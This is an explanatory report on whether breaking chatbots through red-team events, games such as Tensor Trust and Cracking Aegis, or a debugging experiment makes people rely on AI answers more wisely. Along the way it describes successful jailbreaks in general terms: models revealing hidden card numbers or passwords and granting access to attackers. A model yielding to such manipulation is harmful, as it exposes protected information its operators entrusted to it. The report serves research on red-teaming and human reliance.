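# Does breaking AI models make people rely on them more wisely?

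## What overtrust is and how a change in it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from enormous amounts of text. Their answers to questions can be just as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right. Developers have testers attack a model to find its weaknesses before other people do, a practice known as red teaming. A common attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it not to do, such as revealing a secret password.

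Overtrust is trust in a system that is higher than its reliability on the task warrants. Workshops, games and public events now let anyone try to break AI models, and the organisers often hope this will also reduce overtrust. They expect that people who have made an assistant fail themselves will believe its answers less blindly afterwards.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to measure how people use an assistant's ordinary answers before and after they attack it. The existing evidence comes from related activities: chatbot-breaking games, an experiment in which people debugged an AI, training that exposed operators to failures, AI literacy lessons, simulated phishing and misinformation games. The researchers measured different things, and by some common measures, mere suspicion would count as a success.

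### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from older research on automation, where trust means the belief that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person acts on the system's output, which an observer can see directly. People can rely on a system they distrust or ignore one they trust. For example, a driver who thinks poorly of a navigation app may still follow it through an unfamiliar city.

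How closely people's stated trust in an AI matches their behaviour depends on how the match is measured. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, which means the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found correlations between 0.80 and 0.95, but they first pooled everyone's decisions by trust level and then correlated the averages. Pooling removes most of the differences between individuals, so these correlations don't show how well one person's trust score predicts what that person will do.

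Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment is still useful because it separates over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong output, from under-reliance, which is rejecting a right one. They gave each person 30 problems. On each problem, the person decided alone, saw the AI's prediction, decided again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some of the participants were doctors making diagnoses. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The experiment didn't assign trust levels at random, so these results don't prove that trust caused the differences. But they are what one would expect if lower trust made people less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

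A lower average trust score on a questionnaire at the end of a workshop shows only that attitudes changed. Participants might now accept fewer wrong answers, reject more right ones, or behave exactly as before. The goal is appropriate reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues describe as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case.

### Two ratios for people who decide first

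Many experiments don't measure overtrust directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that the most common measure, used in 16, was how often the final decision was correct. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI. A person who agrees with everything the AI says will score well on both measures if the AI is usually right.

A better design has people commit themselves before they see the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies participants made a first decision, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios on this design. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, covers the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right:

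$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first decisions the person corrected}}{\text{all wrong first decisions where the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, covers the opposite cases:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right first decisions the person kept}}{\text{all right first decisions where the AI was wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and someone with perfect judgement would score 1 on each. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

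Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. By design, half of the advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. This means that they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Because these rates are so close, the high RSR probably reflects a general habit of sticking with one's first answer, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group, which also saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI's advice, switched 39% of the time when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong, a larger gap. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change.

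The ratios leave out every case where the person's first decision and the AI's advice agree, because nobody can then tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. A more serious limit for chat assistants is that the ratios also leave out anyone who made no first decision, and people often ask a chatbot something because they have no answer of their own.

### Discrimination and general distrust

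Signal detection theory offers a measure that works with or without a first decision. It gives separate scores for how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones (discrimination, written d′ and read "d-prime") and how inclined the person is to accept outputs in general (response bias, written c).

The calculation starts from two acceptance rates. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. The function z turns a percentage into a distance on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 40% becomes −0.25. Then

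$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

A d′ of zero means that the person accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, and larger values mean better judgement. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a negative value of the bias, c, means that the person tends to accept the AI's advice, and a positive value means that they tend to reject it.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Before a workshop, people accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Here are two results the workshop might have.

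| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Result A | 60 (75%) | 9 (45%) | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Result B | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Over-reliance fell in both results. An evaluation that tested people only on wrong answers would show a drop from 60% to 45% in result A, which would look like an improvement. But people in result A accept 3 fewer wrong answers and also 12 fewer right ones, so they make the correct call on 71 of the 100 answers, down from 80. In result B they accept 4 fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones, so they make the correct call on 84.

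Result A shows general distrust, a greater readiness to reject everything, along with slightly worse judgement of which answers were right. If people had kept their old d′ of 1.03 and only become suspicious enough to accept 45% of the wrong answers, they would still have accepted about 82% of the right ones, rather than the 75% they did accept.

Whether result A is a loss overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 12 right answers lost for every 3 wrong ones avoided, the change is a net benefit only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true outside the laboratory. Rejecting an answer there often means looking it up, which may take a minute, while acting on a wrong answer about medication could put someone in hospital.

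*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) contains a real example of the same problem in the other direction. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no sign that people had become better at spotting errors. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

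People may not rely on AI too much to begin with. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Putting those rates into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a clearly positive c, so these people were poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take any. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so making them more suspicious would mostly have led them to reject correct answers. The same may not be true of people using chat assistants, since the people in these datasets had a judgement of their own to defend. But a workshop designed to lower trust needs evidence that its participants trust AI too much.

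A short test contains few wrong answers, so a participant may accept none of them, which makes F zero and z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding a half to each count before dividing. Someone who accepts none of four wrong answers then gets an F of 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. This keeps z finite, but four answers are still weak evidence about any one person.

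### From a broken chatbot to a better decision

Suppose someone spends an hour breaking a chatbot and a week later asks an assistant about a tax rule. Five things have to happen in order for that hour to produce something like result B.

The person has to see a failure. Some attackers never get one, and others get a wrong output and don't recognise it as wrong.

Next, they have to attribute the failure to the model rather than to the trick. A player who extracts a secret password by asking for it as a poem could conclude that the model is unreliable, but could equally conclude that they are clever, or that any system will misbehave if someone tries hard enough.

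To rely on a model more wisely, people who have jailbroken it also have to expect it to fail in ordinary use. That is a bigger inference than it seems, because a jailbreak shows that a model will break its rules under pressure from an attacker. The same model could still be accurate about tax rules when someone asks an ordinary question, or the reverse.

After that, the lesson has to come to mind at the right moment. People who ask an assistant for help are trying to get something done and aren't grading its accuracy. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle wrong answers from AI systems, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that people in cooperative conversation rarely question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

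Finally, the person has to spot the wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (thinking that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision), and each can occur without the others. A sceptical user may not bother to check, and one who does check may miss the error. In one of the experiments they review, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. But descriptions of where a system tended to fail did help people detect errors in three kinds of task.

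Even if four people in five managed each step, only about a third would get through all five. The effect also depends on which step fails. If an early one fails, for example because the player credits the AI's mistake to their own cunning, the workshop changes nothing. If the person lacks only the ability to spot the wrong answer, they become suspicious of the AI but can't tell which answers to doubt, which leads to result A. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) may have seen something similar in *To Err Is AI!*. They expected practice at finding an AI's mistakes to make people more discerning, but found that people relied on it less.

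### How often current assistants are wrong

An error rate of 20 in 100 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the best current models do much better on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated runs and closely related versions of a question. Weaker models, including fast, cheap ones, did far worse on this stricter test, and one scored 18.6%.

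These are not error rates for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one of five models had already failed, so the test is harsher than a random sample of easy questions, but it leaves out the obscure facts and local rules that real users also ask about. Two to four errors in 100 is reasonable only as a working figure for a strong model on simple questions.

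The errors also cluster. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of what models can make out in images, found that accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% depending on the model. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which don't. If all of an assistant's errors were random and it was more accurate than its user, the user would get the most answers right by accepting everything. A workshop could raise d′ by teaching people not to trust the assistant to count things in a photograph, whereas telling them that it sometimes makes mistakes would mostly move c.

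Rare errors are hard to guard against, even for an attentive person. Before the imaginary workshop, people rejected 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If they did the same with an assistant that is right 97% of the time, they would reject 97 right answers and 12 wrong ones out of every 1,000. Nearly nine in ten of their rejections would be mistaken, compared with half when the assistant was right 80% of the time. People whose suspicions keep turning out to be unfounded will probably stop having them, and experiments on automation have long found that people check a reliable machine less than they should. General distrust also does more harm relative to its benefit when errors are rare. With this assistant, a workshop that had the effect of result A would lead people to reject 4 or 5 more wrong answers per 1,000, but also about 145 more right ones.

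Signal detection theory has a formula for how suspicious a person ought to be. In the version that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies to checking an AI's work, slightly simplified here, a person should reject an answer when it looks at least β* times more like a wrong answer than a right one:

$$\beta^{*}=\frac{\text{share of answers that are right}}{\text{share that are wrong}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a needless rejection}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

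If missing an error is as bad as a needless check, β* is 4 for the assistant that is right 80% of the time and about 32 for the one that is right 97% of the time. So as assistants improve, people should need stronger evidence before they reject an answer. But if missing an error is 50 times as bad as a needless check, β* for the better assistant falls to about 0.65, and it makes sense to check even an answer that doesn't look suspicious. The right amount of suspicion is therefore different for a drug dose and a film recommendation, even when both come from the same assistant.

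## Games and public events where people break chatbots

The official purpose of chatbot-breaking events is usually to find failures, so organisers mostly count how often the models failed and rarely measure anything like d′.

One of the largest events was the Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. A White House official called it the first public event of its kind (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). There, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). They had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks (newsletter item, *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*). When contestants thought they had made a model fail, they submitted the conversation for grading.

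The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted failures, or about 1.2 accepted failures per person. The three winners had 58 between them, so some people probably had none.

These numbers describe the models, as do the key findings of the organisers' later report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The 2024 follow-up event moved further towards professional testing. Participants practised reporting flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024).

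Smaller events put more weight on what participants learn. At TrustCon 2025, a conference for people who work on online safety, participants tried to get harmful or false answers from a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor called "Ask the Historian". *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*, by the organisers Weedon, Skeadas and Amos (2025), describes many chatbot failures but no test of the participants.

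At Duke University, Brinnae Bent gives her students an assignment called Hack Your Grade. They talk to a chatbot instructed not to award an A, and the grade it gives them is their real grade for the assignment. In an interview on a site run by OpenAI, Bent says that students found it fun and that it helped them understand the limits of models. The grade mostly measures how good a student was at getting around the chatbot's instructions.

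### Which failures people see

The most popular task at DEF CON, with 2,350 conversations, was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. A contestant who succeeded learned that the model could be made to reveal secret information, but learned very little about whether its answers were accurate.

Other tasks were closer to everyday mistakes. Nine of the 21 mainly involved getting a model to state something false, get a sum wrong or contradict itself, and they accounted for 38% of the conversations. In one, participants had to get the model to describe an invented ocean, city or mountain range as real. If breaking models does make people better at judging answers, tasks like these seem the most likely to do it.

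According to the organisers' report, the most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from normal requests, which suggests that attacks and ordinary use are more alike than they look. When people tell a model what they think and give it some background, they can unintentionally push it towards the answer they want to hear, even if that answer is wrong. A contestant who noticed this would have learned something useful about every later conversation, but it is unknown whether contestants did notice.

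At the TrustCon workshop, a participant gave the history tutor the made-up claim that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and the model kept treating it as true. Weedon and colleagues worry about students relying on a tool that does this.

But the participant who invented the fact knew that it was false, unlike a student who had picked it up from a bad website. Attackers usually decide in advance what the error will be, so they practice causing errors much more than noticing them. The DEF CON tasks were a partial exception because some of them gave contestants a reason to check the model's answers. To know that a model had got a sum wrong, a contestant had to work out the right answer, and several of the misinformation tasks required an error that someone could verify on Wikipedia.

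For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three events. They concluded that public events help to educate people about how models fail. But one interviewee, an expert on auditing algorithms, complained that testers try as many things as they can but are "not performing daily activities", meaning that red teaming misses harms that appear only in real use. The same gap could limit what testers learn, because trying to trip a model up is very unlike using it to get work done.

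### Cracking Aegis

*Cracking Aegis* is a text-based game about privacy. The player investigates an abandoned nuclear laboratory where only an AI called Aegis remains, and pretends to be the missing chief scientist, Dr Evelyn Smith. After an identity check, there are six scenes, and in most of them the player has to talk Aegis into giving up something private, such as a password or surveillance footage. The player learns that the laboratory was illegally collecting citizens' biometric data. At the end, the player finds a hard drive full of this data and decides whether to publish it, hand it to the authorities, hide it or destroy it.

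*Cracking Aegis* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which OpenAI's GPT-4o plays a character called Aegis. Early testers found the character too easy to persuade, so the designers made it more guarded. They also didn't want players to get completely stuck, so Aegis is meant to resist for a while and then give in.

Twenty-two people completed the study. Most were Chinese, and nearly two-thirds were between 18 and 24. They played over a video call, typing messages that a researcher pasted into the game. Twenty-one finished every scene, after an average of 34 rounds of dialogue. In the other player's game, the model's replies drifted from the script before the final decision. The researchers logged what everyone typed and interviewed the players after each scene and again at the end.

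Many players said the game had made them think about their own data. Ten worried about how AI systems store or share personal information, and eight said they planned to protect theirs better, for example with stronger passwords. One regretted having given AI tools her student ID. Two noticed that the stories they had invented to fool Aegis contained details from their own lives. Others said their tactics reminded them of phone scams, including ones that target elderly people.

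These reactions are sensible, but they concern what people share with an assistant rather than whether they overtrust its answers. Someone could stop giving a chatbot any personal details and still accept every answer it gave.

The evidence is thin even for the privacy effect. Fu and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't check later whether any players had changed a password. Their interview questions also invited positive answers. One was "What best practices for privacy did you take away from the game?", which assumes that players had learned some.

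The game contains one small test of behaviour. In an office scene, the player must decide whether to click a link in an urgent phishing email, a fake message meant to trick the reader into giving something away. Fourteen of the 22 players clicked it, even though they had recently practised deception themselves by impersonating someone and persuading Aegis to reveal secrets.

This isn't as bad as it sounds, because at least two of them suspected the email and clicked anyway since it was only a game. There was also no comparison group, so we can't know how many would have clicked if they hadn't been playing the attacker. Still, the result is hardly a sign that practice at deceiving makes people alert to deception, which is the hope behind this design and behind games in which players spread misinformation. One player who clicked said that she would slow down next time, probably because she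 had fallen for the email herself.

### Repairs and reuse in Tensor Trust

The best behavioural records come from Tensor Trust, an online game that started in 2023. Each player has a virtual bank account and writes instructions that tell a language model how to guard it. Other players try to get past the model by sending it text. If the model's whole reply is "access granted", the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the money. The owner can then see the attacker's text, the model's reply and the amount taken.

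The players were therefore relying on a model to do a job, and could see exactly how it had failed. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied what they did next, using all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. In most of the rest, players were testing their own defences.

Only 27% of owners came back to the game within a week of a successful break-in, so many had little chance to learn from it. Among those who did come back, 78% put a changed defence in place that week, 42% tried the attack on their own defence and 45% used it against somebody else.

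Chen and colleagues also checked whether the repairs worked. They grouped attacks into families by how much of their wording they shared. They then compared how often the same family got through before and after the owner changed the defence, and subtracted any change in that family's success against other players over the same period. The result depends on how similar two attacks have to be to count as the same family. The similarity score they used, the Jaccard index, divides the number of short text fragments that two attacks share by the number that appear in either one:

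$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A score of 1 means that two attacks contain the same fragments, and 0 means that they have none in common.

| Later attacks that count as "the same" | Change in success rate after a repair (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | −47.4 | −60.9 to −35.9 |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | −37.8 | −50.1 to −26.9 |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | −24.5 | −36.2 to −13.3 |
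| Similarity of at least 0.5 | −16.5 | −29.0 to −6.2 |

The repairs worked best against the exact attack that had got through, and the benefit shrank as the comparison widened to include less similar attacks. The wider groups also contain the close copies, so the benefit against the less similar attacks alone may be smaller still. Each row of the table uses a somewhat different set of 126 to 203 break-ins, and players chose when to make repairs, so the exact rate of decline isn't reliable. But the decline looks like a problem for any workshop that hopes for transfer, meaning that practice with one kind of failure changes how people deal with another. Even the least similar attacks in the table are reworded versions of the same attack, while a jailbreak and a wrong answer about a train timetable have much less in common.

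Owners responded to failures mostly by rewriting the instructions (91% of changes) and rarely by switching to a different model (7%). They may have blamed their own wording and still thought well of the model. The pattern might also mean very little, because the game offered only three models and its purpose was writing defences.

Players copied attacks that had worked on them. Within a week, they used 10.0% of these texts against someone else, compared with 0.03% of comparable texts that were circulating at the same time but had never reached them.

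Players also paid close attention to the game's scoring and learned from it which attacks had worked. Sometimes the model's reply began with "access granted" and then continued, so the game scored the attack as a failure. A research assistant who read a sample of these replies judged that 98% seemed to grant access at least partly. Players still reused such attacks only 1.0% of the time, close to the 0.7% for plain failures. In ordinary use, nobody scores an assistant's answers, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

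The people who learned most from being attacked were already active players. Those who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had succeeded against them than one that had failed. For those who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Most people at a workshop for the general public would be like the second group.

Tensor Trust also shows a drawback of teaching people with working attacks, which is that they may reuse them. In 23.2% of the successful break-ins that Chen and colleagues traced, the attacker had received the same text from someone else before first using it. They suggest describing the technique to victims without showing them the full text. Workshop organisers could do the same, although a description might be a less vivid lesson. The models in the game date from 2023, so the success rates are out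 of date, but there is less reason to think that the players' habits have changed.

### Distress and belief

Breaking a model can hurt the person who does it, particularly when they are trying to make it produce cruel statements about people like themselves. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 current or former students of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities and have a derogatory word for them. For 45 minutes, participants tried to get chatbots to produce stereotypes about people who had studied there. Most attacked ChatGPT. The group made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

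Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the task. Their distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations and their negative emotions by about 1.00, both large effects. These are standard deviations of the change across participants. They also became more conscious of stigma, and their regard for their group fell, though their self-esteem as individuals didn't measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

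This happened despite careful precautions. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, people trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and everyone had a break with an optional guided meditation. An open public event is unlikely to offer all of that. The study had no control group, so some of the distress could have come from reading insults rather than from provoking them, and the researchers did not follow up to see how long the distress lasted.

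Most participants were still glad to have taken part, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. One participant came closer than anyone else in these studies to describing the effect organisers hope for. She had come to trust AI a lot because it had got better at finding research papers. After attacking it, she said, she realised that it still had shortcomings and wasn't always right. She said she would probably never have learned this otherwise, because she had no reason to confront an AI in everyday life. Another participant had thought it would be impossible to get the chatbot to produce harmful language and was surprised by how smoothly it complied.

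By contrast, when the model insulted graduates like them, other participants took this as a sign of what society really thinks. One said it felt as though "the whole world is speaking to me", since the model had learned from everyone's writing. Kim and colleagues report that some participants accepted the insults as authoritative truth, even though they had just spent several minutes pushing the model to produce them.

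People who make this mistake treat the output they force from a model as more honest than its normal output, which is different from deciding that their own cunning caused the failure. A successful attack could make their overtrust worse. The mistake may be more likely when the output confirms something they already fear, and would be less likely in a workshop about arithmetic errors. Kim and colleagues also attribute it to a lack of knowledge about AI, and they recommend teaching participants beforehand about the kinds of harmful output models produce.

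### When the attack fails

Some people try to break a model and can't. The obvious worry is that they will come away trusting it more than before.

No known experiment has measured trust or reliance after failed attacks, and the only relevant remark comes from one participant in Kim and colleagues' study. She said that when her attack failed, she "agreed more with the AI's responses" and felt relieved. However, she was agreeing with a reply that rejected prejudice against her, not deciding whether to accept a factual claim. Another participant failed at every attempt and mainly felt ashamed, because he had drawn on his own experiences to try to make the chatbot call him inferior.

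Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose a participant thinks that a model is equally likely to be weak, so that 80% of beginners can break it within an hour, or strong, so that only 10% can. If she tries for an hour and fails, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is strong becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2}\approx 0.82$$

Someone who spends an hour failing to break a chatbot is right to think that it is probably hard to break. She should expect more accurate answers from it only to the extent that accuracy is related to resistance to attack. The two may be somewhat related, since a developer who puts effort into one may well put effort into the other. But an hour of failed attacks is weak evidence about accuracy, and she could easily read too much into it.

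Organisers can avoid the problem by choosing a target people can beat. Fu and colleagues did this by tuning Aegis, and Bent built her grading chatbot on GPT-4o mini, a small model far weaker than today's best. But participants may reasonably decide that the failure is evidence only about an old or deliberately weakened system, not about the assistant on their phone. If developers make their models harder to break, organisers will increasingly have to choose between a realistic target that most beginners can't break and an easy one that participants can dismiss.

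Kim and colleagues suggest making the work less distressing by having organisers count a model's safe replies as achievements, along with its harmful ones. That seems kinder, but it might also leave people with a better impression of the model, so anyone who tries it in a workshop against overtrust should check for that.

### Enjoyment

People were breaking chatbots for fun before anyone organised workshops about it. For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who did so in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They recruited the most active members of the online community and asked them to recommend others. The interviewees were motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, and partly by concern about the harm models might do. Many borrowed ideas from one another and were careful to give credit.

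The fun arguably makes the learning possible. Most people have no reason to look for an assistant's mistakes, as the participant in Korea pointed out, and a game gives them one. About 2,500 people queued at DEF CON before the doors opened, according to the organisers' slides. Games also keep people trying, which gives them more chances to see a model fail. Players of *Cracking Aegis* played an average of 34 rounds. Bent argues that her students have to test, observe, revise and try again, which they wouldn't do if they only read about the subject.

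One person Inie and colleagues interviewed thought that playfulness directly protected him from overtrust. He liked to call prompts spells and models demons. Treating them as magic he didn't understand, he said, stopped him from "believing your own hype" about what models could do. But he was an enthusiast with a doctorate describing his own state of mind. It's also possible that people who enjoy breaking AI are already sceptical of it.

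The opposing argument is that studies have shown only that people enjoy these activities. Nobody seems to have measured how people used an assistant's ordinary answers after a chatbot-breaking game or event, though this report may have missed a recent study. The evidence consists of interviews, mostly with volunteers and mostly held right after the activity, and logs from a game that measured something else. Students who had fun may think they learned a lot, and their teacher may agree, even if the students got no better at spotting wrong answers. The activity could even backfire if it made people overestimate their skill. Kim and colleagues' participants said they felt more confident in handling AI, and people who feel sure they will catch its mistakes might check less.

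The evidence that people enjoy breaking chatbots comes largely from what they said in interviews. Only Kim and colleagues measured participants' emotions with a standard questionnaire before and after the task, and positive emotions didn't measurably change. Their task was unpleasant, so a friendlier game might well do better. Still, the interviews show that many people like breaking chatbots and want to do more of it. There is less evidence about how it affects their use of an assistant's answers.

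If people enjoy an event, its organisers have good reason to expect them to turn up and keep trying. What they learn probably depends less on enjoyment than on which failures they see and whether someone tells them the right answer. Tensor Trust comes closest to demonstrating this. Even with a clear score and a full record of what had gone wrong, its players mostly learned to stop the attack that had just beaten them.

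## An experiment that made people debug an AI before relying on it

Players of Tensor Trust saw a model fail and rewrote its instructions, but they never had to decide whether to believe one of the model's answers. An experiment by He and colleagues came closer to testing the hope behind model-breaking workshops. Participants looked for an AI's mistakes, corrected them, and then decided case by case whether to take its advice. The exercise didn't noticeably help, and it may have made their decisions slightly worse.

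### Ten reviews, eight corrections, ten reviews

The 234 participants came from an online platform for paid studies. They judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Most people find this hard, so everyone got a list of hints. For example, fake reviews tend to contain superlatives and mention husbands or business trips, while genuine ones contain more detail about where things are and how big they are. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each correct answer.

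The advice came from BERT, an older language model that can classify text but can't hold a conversation. On each review, participants first decided alone. They then saw the AI's verdict, with highlights on the ten words that had most influenced it, and decided again. After ten reviews, they estimated how often the AI had been right and filled in a trust questionnaire. Nobody told them the correct answers or the AI's accuracy, which He and colleagues had fixed at eight out of ten.

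The debugging groups then worked through eight more reviews. They saw the AI's verdict straight away, with words highlighted in different colours to show whether the AI had treated them as signs of a fake review or a genuine one. They marked the verdict as right or wrong and changed any highlights they disagreed with. After each review, they learned whether the verdict had been right and which other highlights they should have changed. The 57 people in the control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. Everyone then judged a final ten reviews, with an AI that was again right on eight, and answered the same questions as before.

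The debugging reviews were meant to show the AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses, so its verdict was right on four and wrong on four. Within each four, the highlights helped a reader find the right answer in two reviews but not in the other two.

He and colleagues also varied the order of the reviews, because earlier research suggested that a bad first impression of a system can last. One debugging group saw the eight reviews in random order. Another started with reviews where the AI gave right verdicts and helpful highlights, and finished with ones where it gave wrong verdicts and unhelpful highlights. A third group saw the reverse order. In between, He and colleagues ranked a right verdict with unhelpful highlights above a wrong verdict with helpful ones, because research on public attitudes had found that people care more about an AI's accuracy than about its explanations.

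### What changed

Here are the averages for the debugging groups. RAIR is how often people corrected a wrong first decision when the AI was right, and RSR is how often they kept a correct one when the AI was wrong.

| | First ten reviews | Last ten reviews | Approximate p-value for a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer was correct | 67% | 63% | 0.002 |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 68% | 66% | 0.10 |
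| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% | 0.05 |
| RAIR | 38% | 30% | 0.02 |
| RSR | 64% | 61% | 0.26 |

The published p-values run from 0.736 to 0.998, which makes sense only if the tests were one-sided tests for an improvement. In such a test, a value close to 1 is evidence of a decline, and subtracting it from 1 gives roughly the p-value for that decline. He and colleagues had three hypotheses, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three and required a p-value below 0.017. By that standard, the fall in accuracy is significant, the fall in RAIR just misses (0.019), and the other changes are not significant. Scores on the trust questionnaire dropped slightly, but not significantly.

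It would be useful to know whether people accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, which is what workshop organisers hope for. RSR is a shaky guide to this, because each person got only two wrong verdicts in each set of ten. But the first two rows of the table contain enough information to work it out. Let r be the share of right verdicts that matched people's final answers, and w the share of wrong verdicts that did. Since the AI was right on exactly 80% of the reviews,

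$$0.8r + 0.2w = \text{agreement}, \qquad 0.8r + 0.2(1-w) = \text{accuracy}$$

Solving these gives an r of 72% before the debugging and 68% after it, while w went from about 53% to about 58%. The published averages are rounded, so the true rise in w could be anywhere between zero and ten points. People ended up agreeing with fewer right verdicts and at least as many wrong ones. This is worse than result A, the imaginary workshop that produced general distrust, where people at least accepted fewer wrong answers.

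It's not clear that the debugging was to blame. The study took people 51 minutes on average, when He and colleagues had expected 30, and the participants may have been tired by the end. Comparing them with the control group doesn't rule this out, because He and colleagues found no significant difference among the four groups in how much reliance had changed, or in how people relied on the AI in the last ten reviews.

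The researchers also counted the people who did about as well as the AI or better on the last ten reviews, leaving out anyone who had agreed with it every time. Of the 177 people who did the debugging, 32 (18%) met this standard, as did 11 of the 57 controls (19%).

He and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect a moderate difference between groups, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit or a small harm. They say they can't conclude that debugging doesn't help. But no large improvement showed up, which is evidence against expecting one from an hour of finding faults.

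### Bad first impressions

He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. The group that went from bad to good shows the clearest decline. Its RAIR fell from 43% to 29%, which passes the threshold, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 63%. By the same calculation as above, these people agreed with 74% of right verdicts before debugging and 68% after, while their agreement with wrong verdicts stayed at about 58%.

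However, this group began with a higher RAIR than the debugging groups' average, so some of the fall could be chance variation evening out. A follow-up test on its RAIR found no significant difference, and neither did the comparisons between groups. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the order of the reviews mattered, though it may have.

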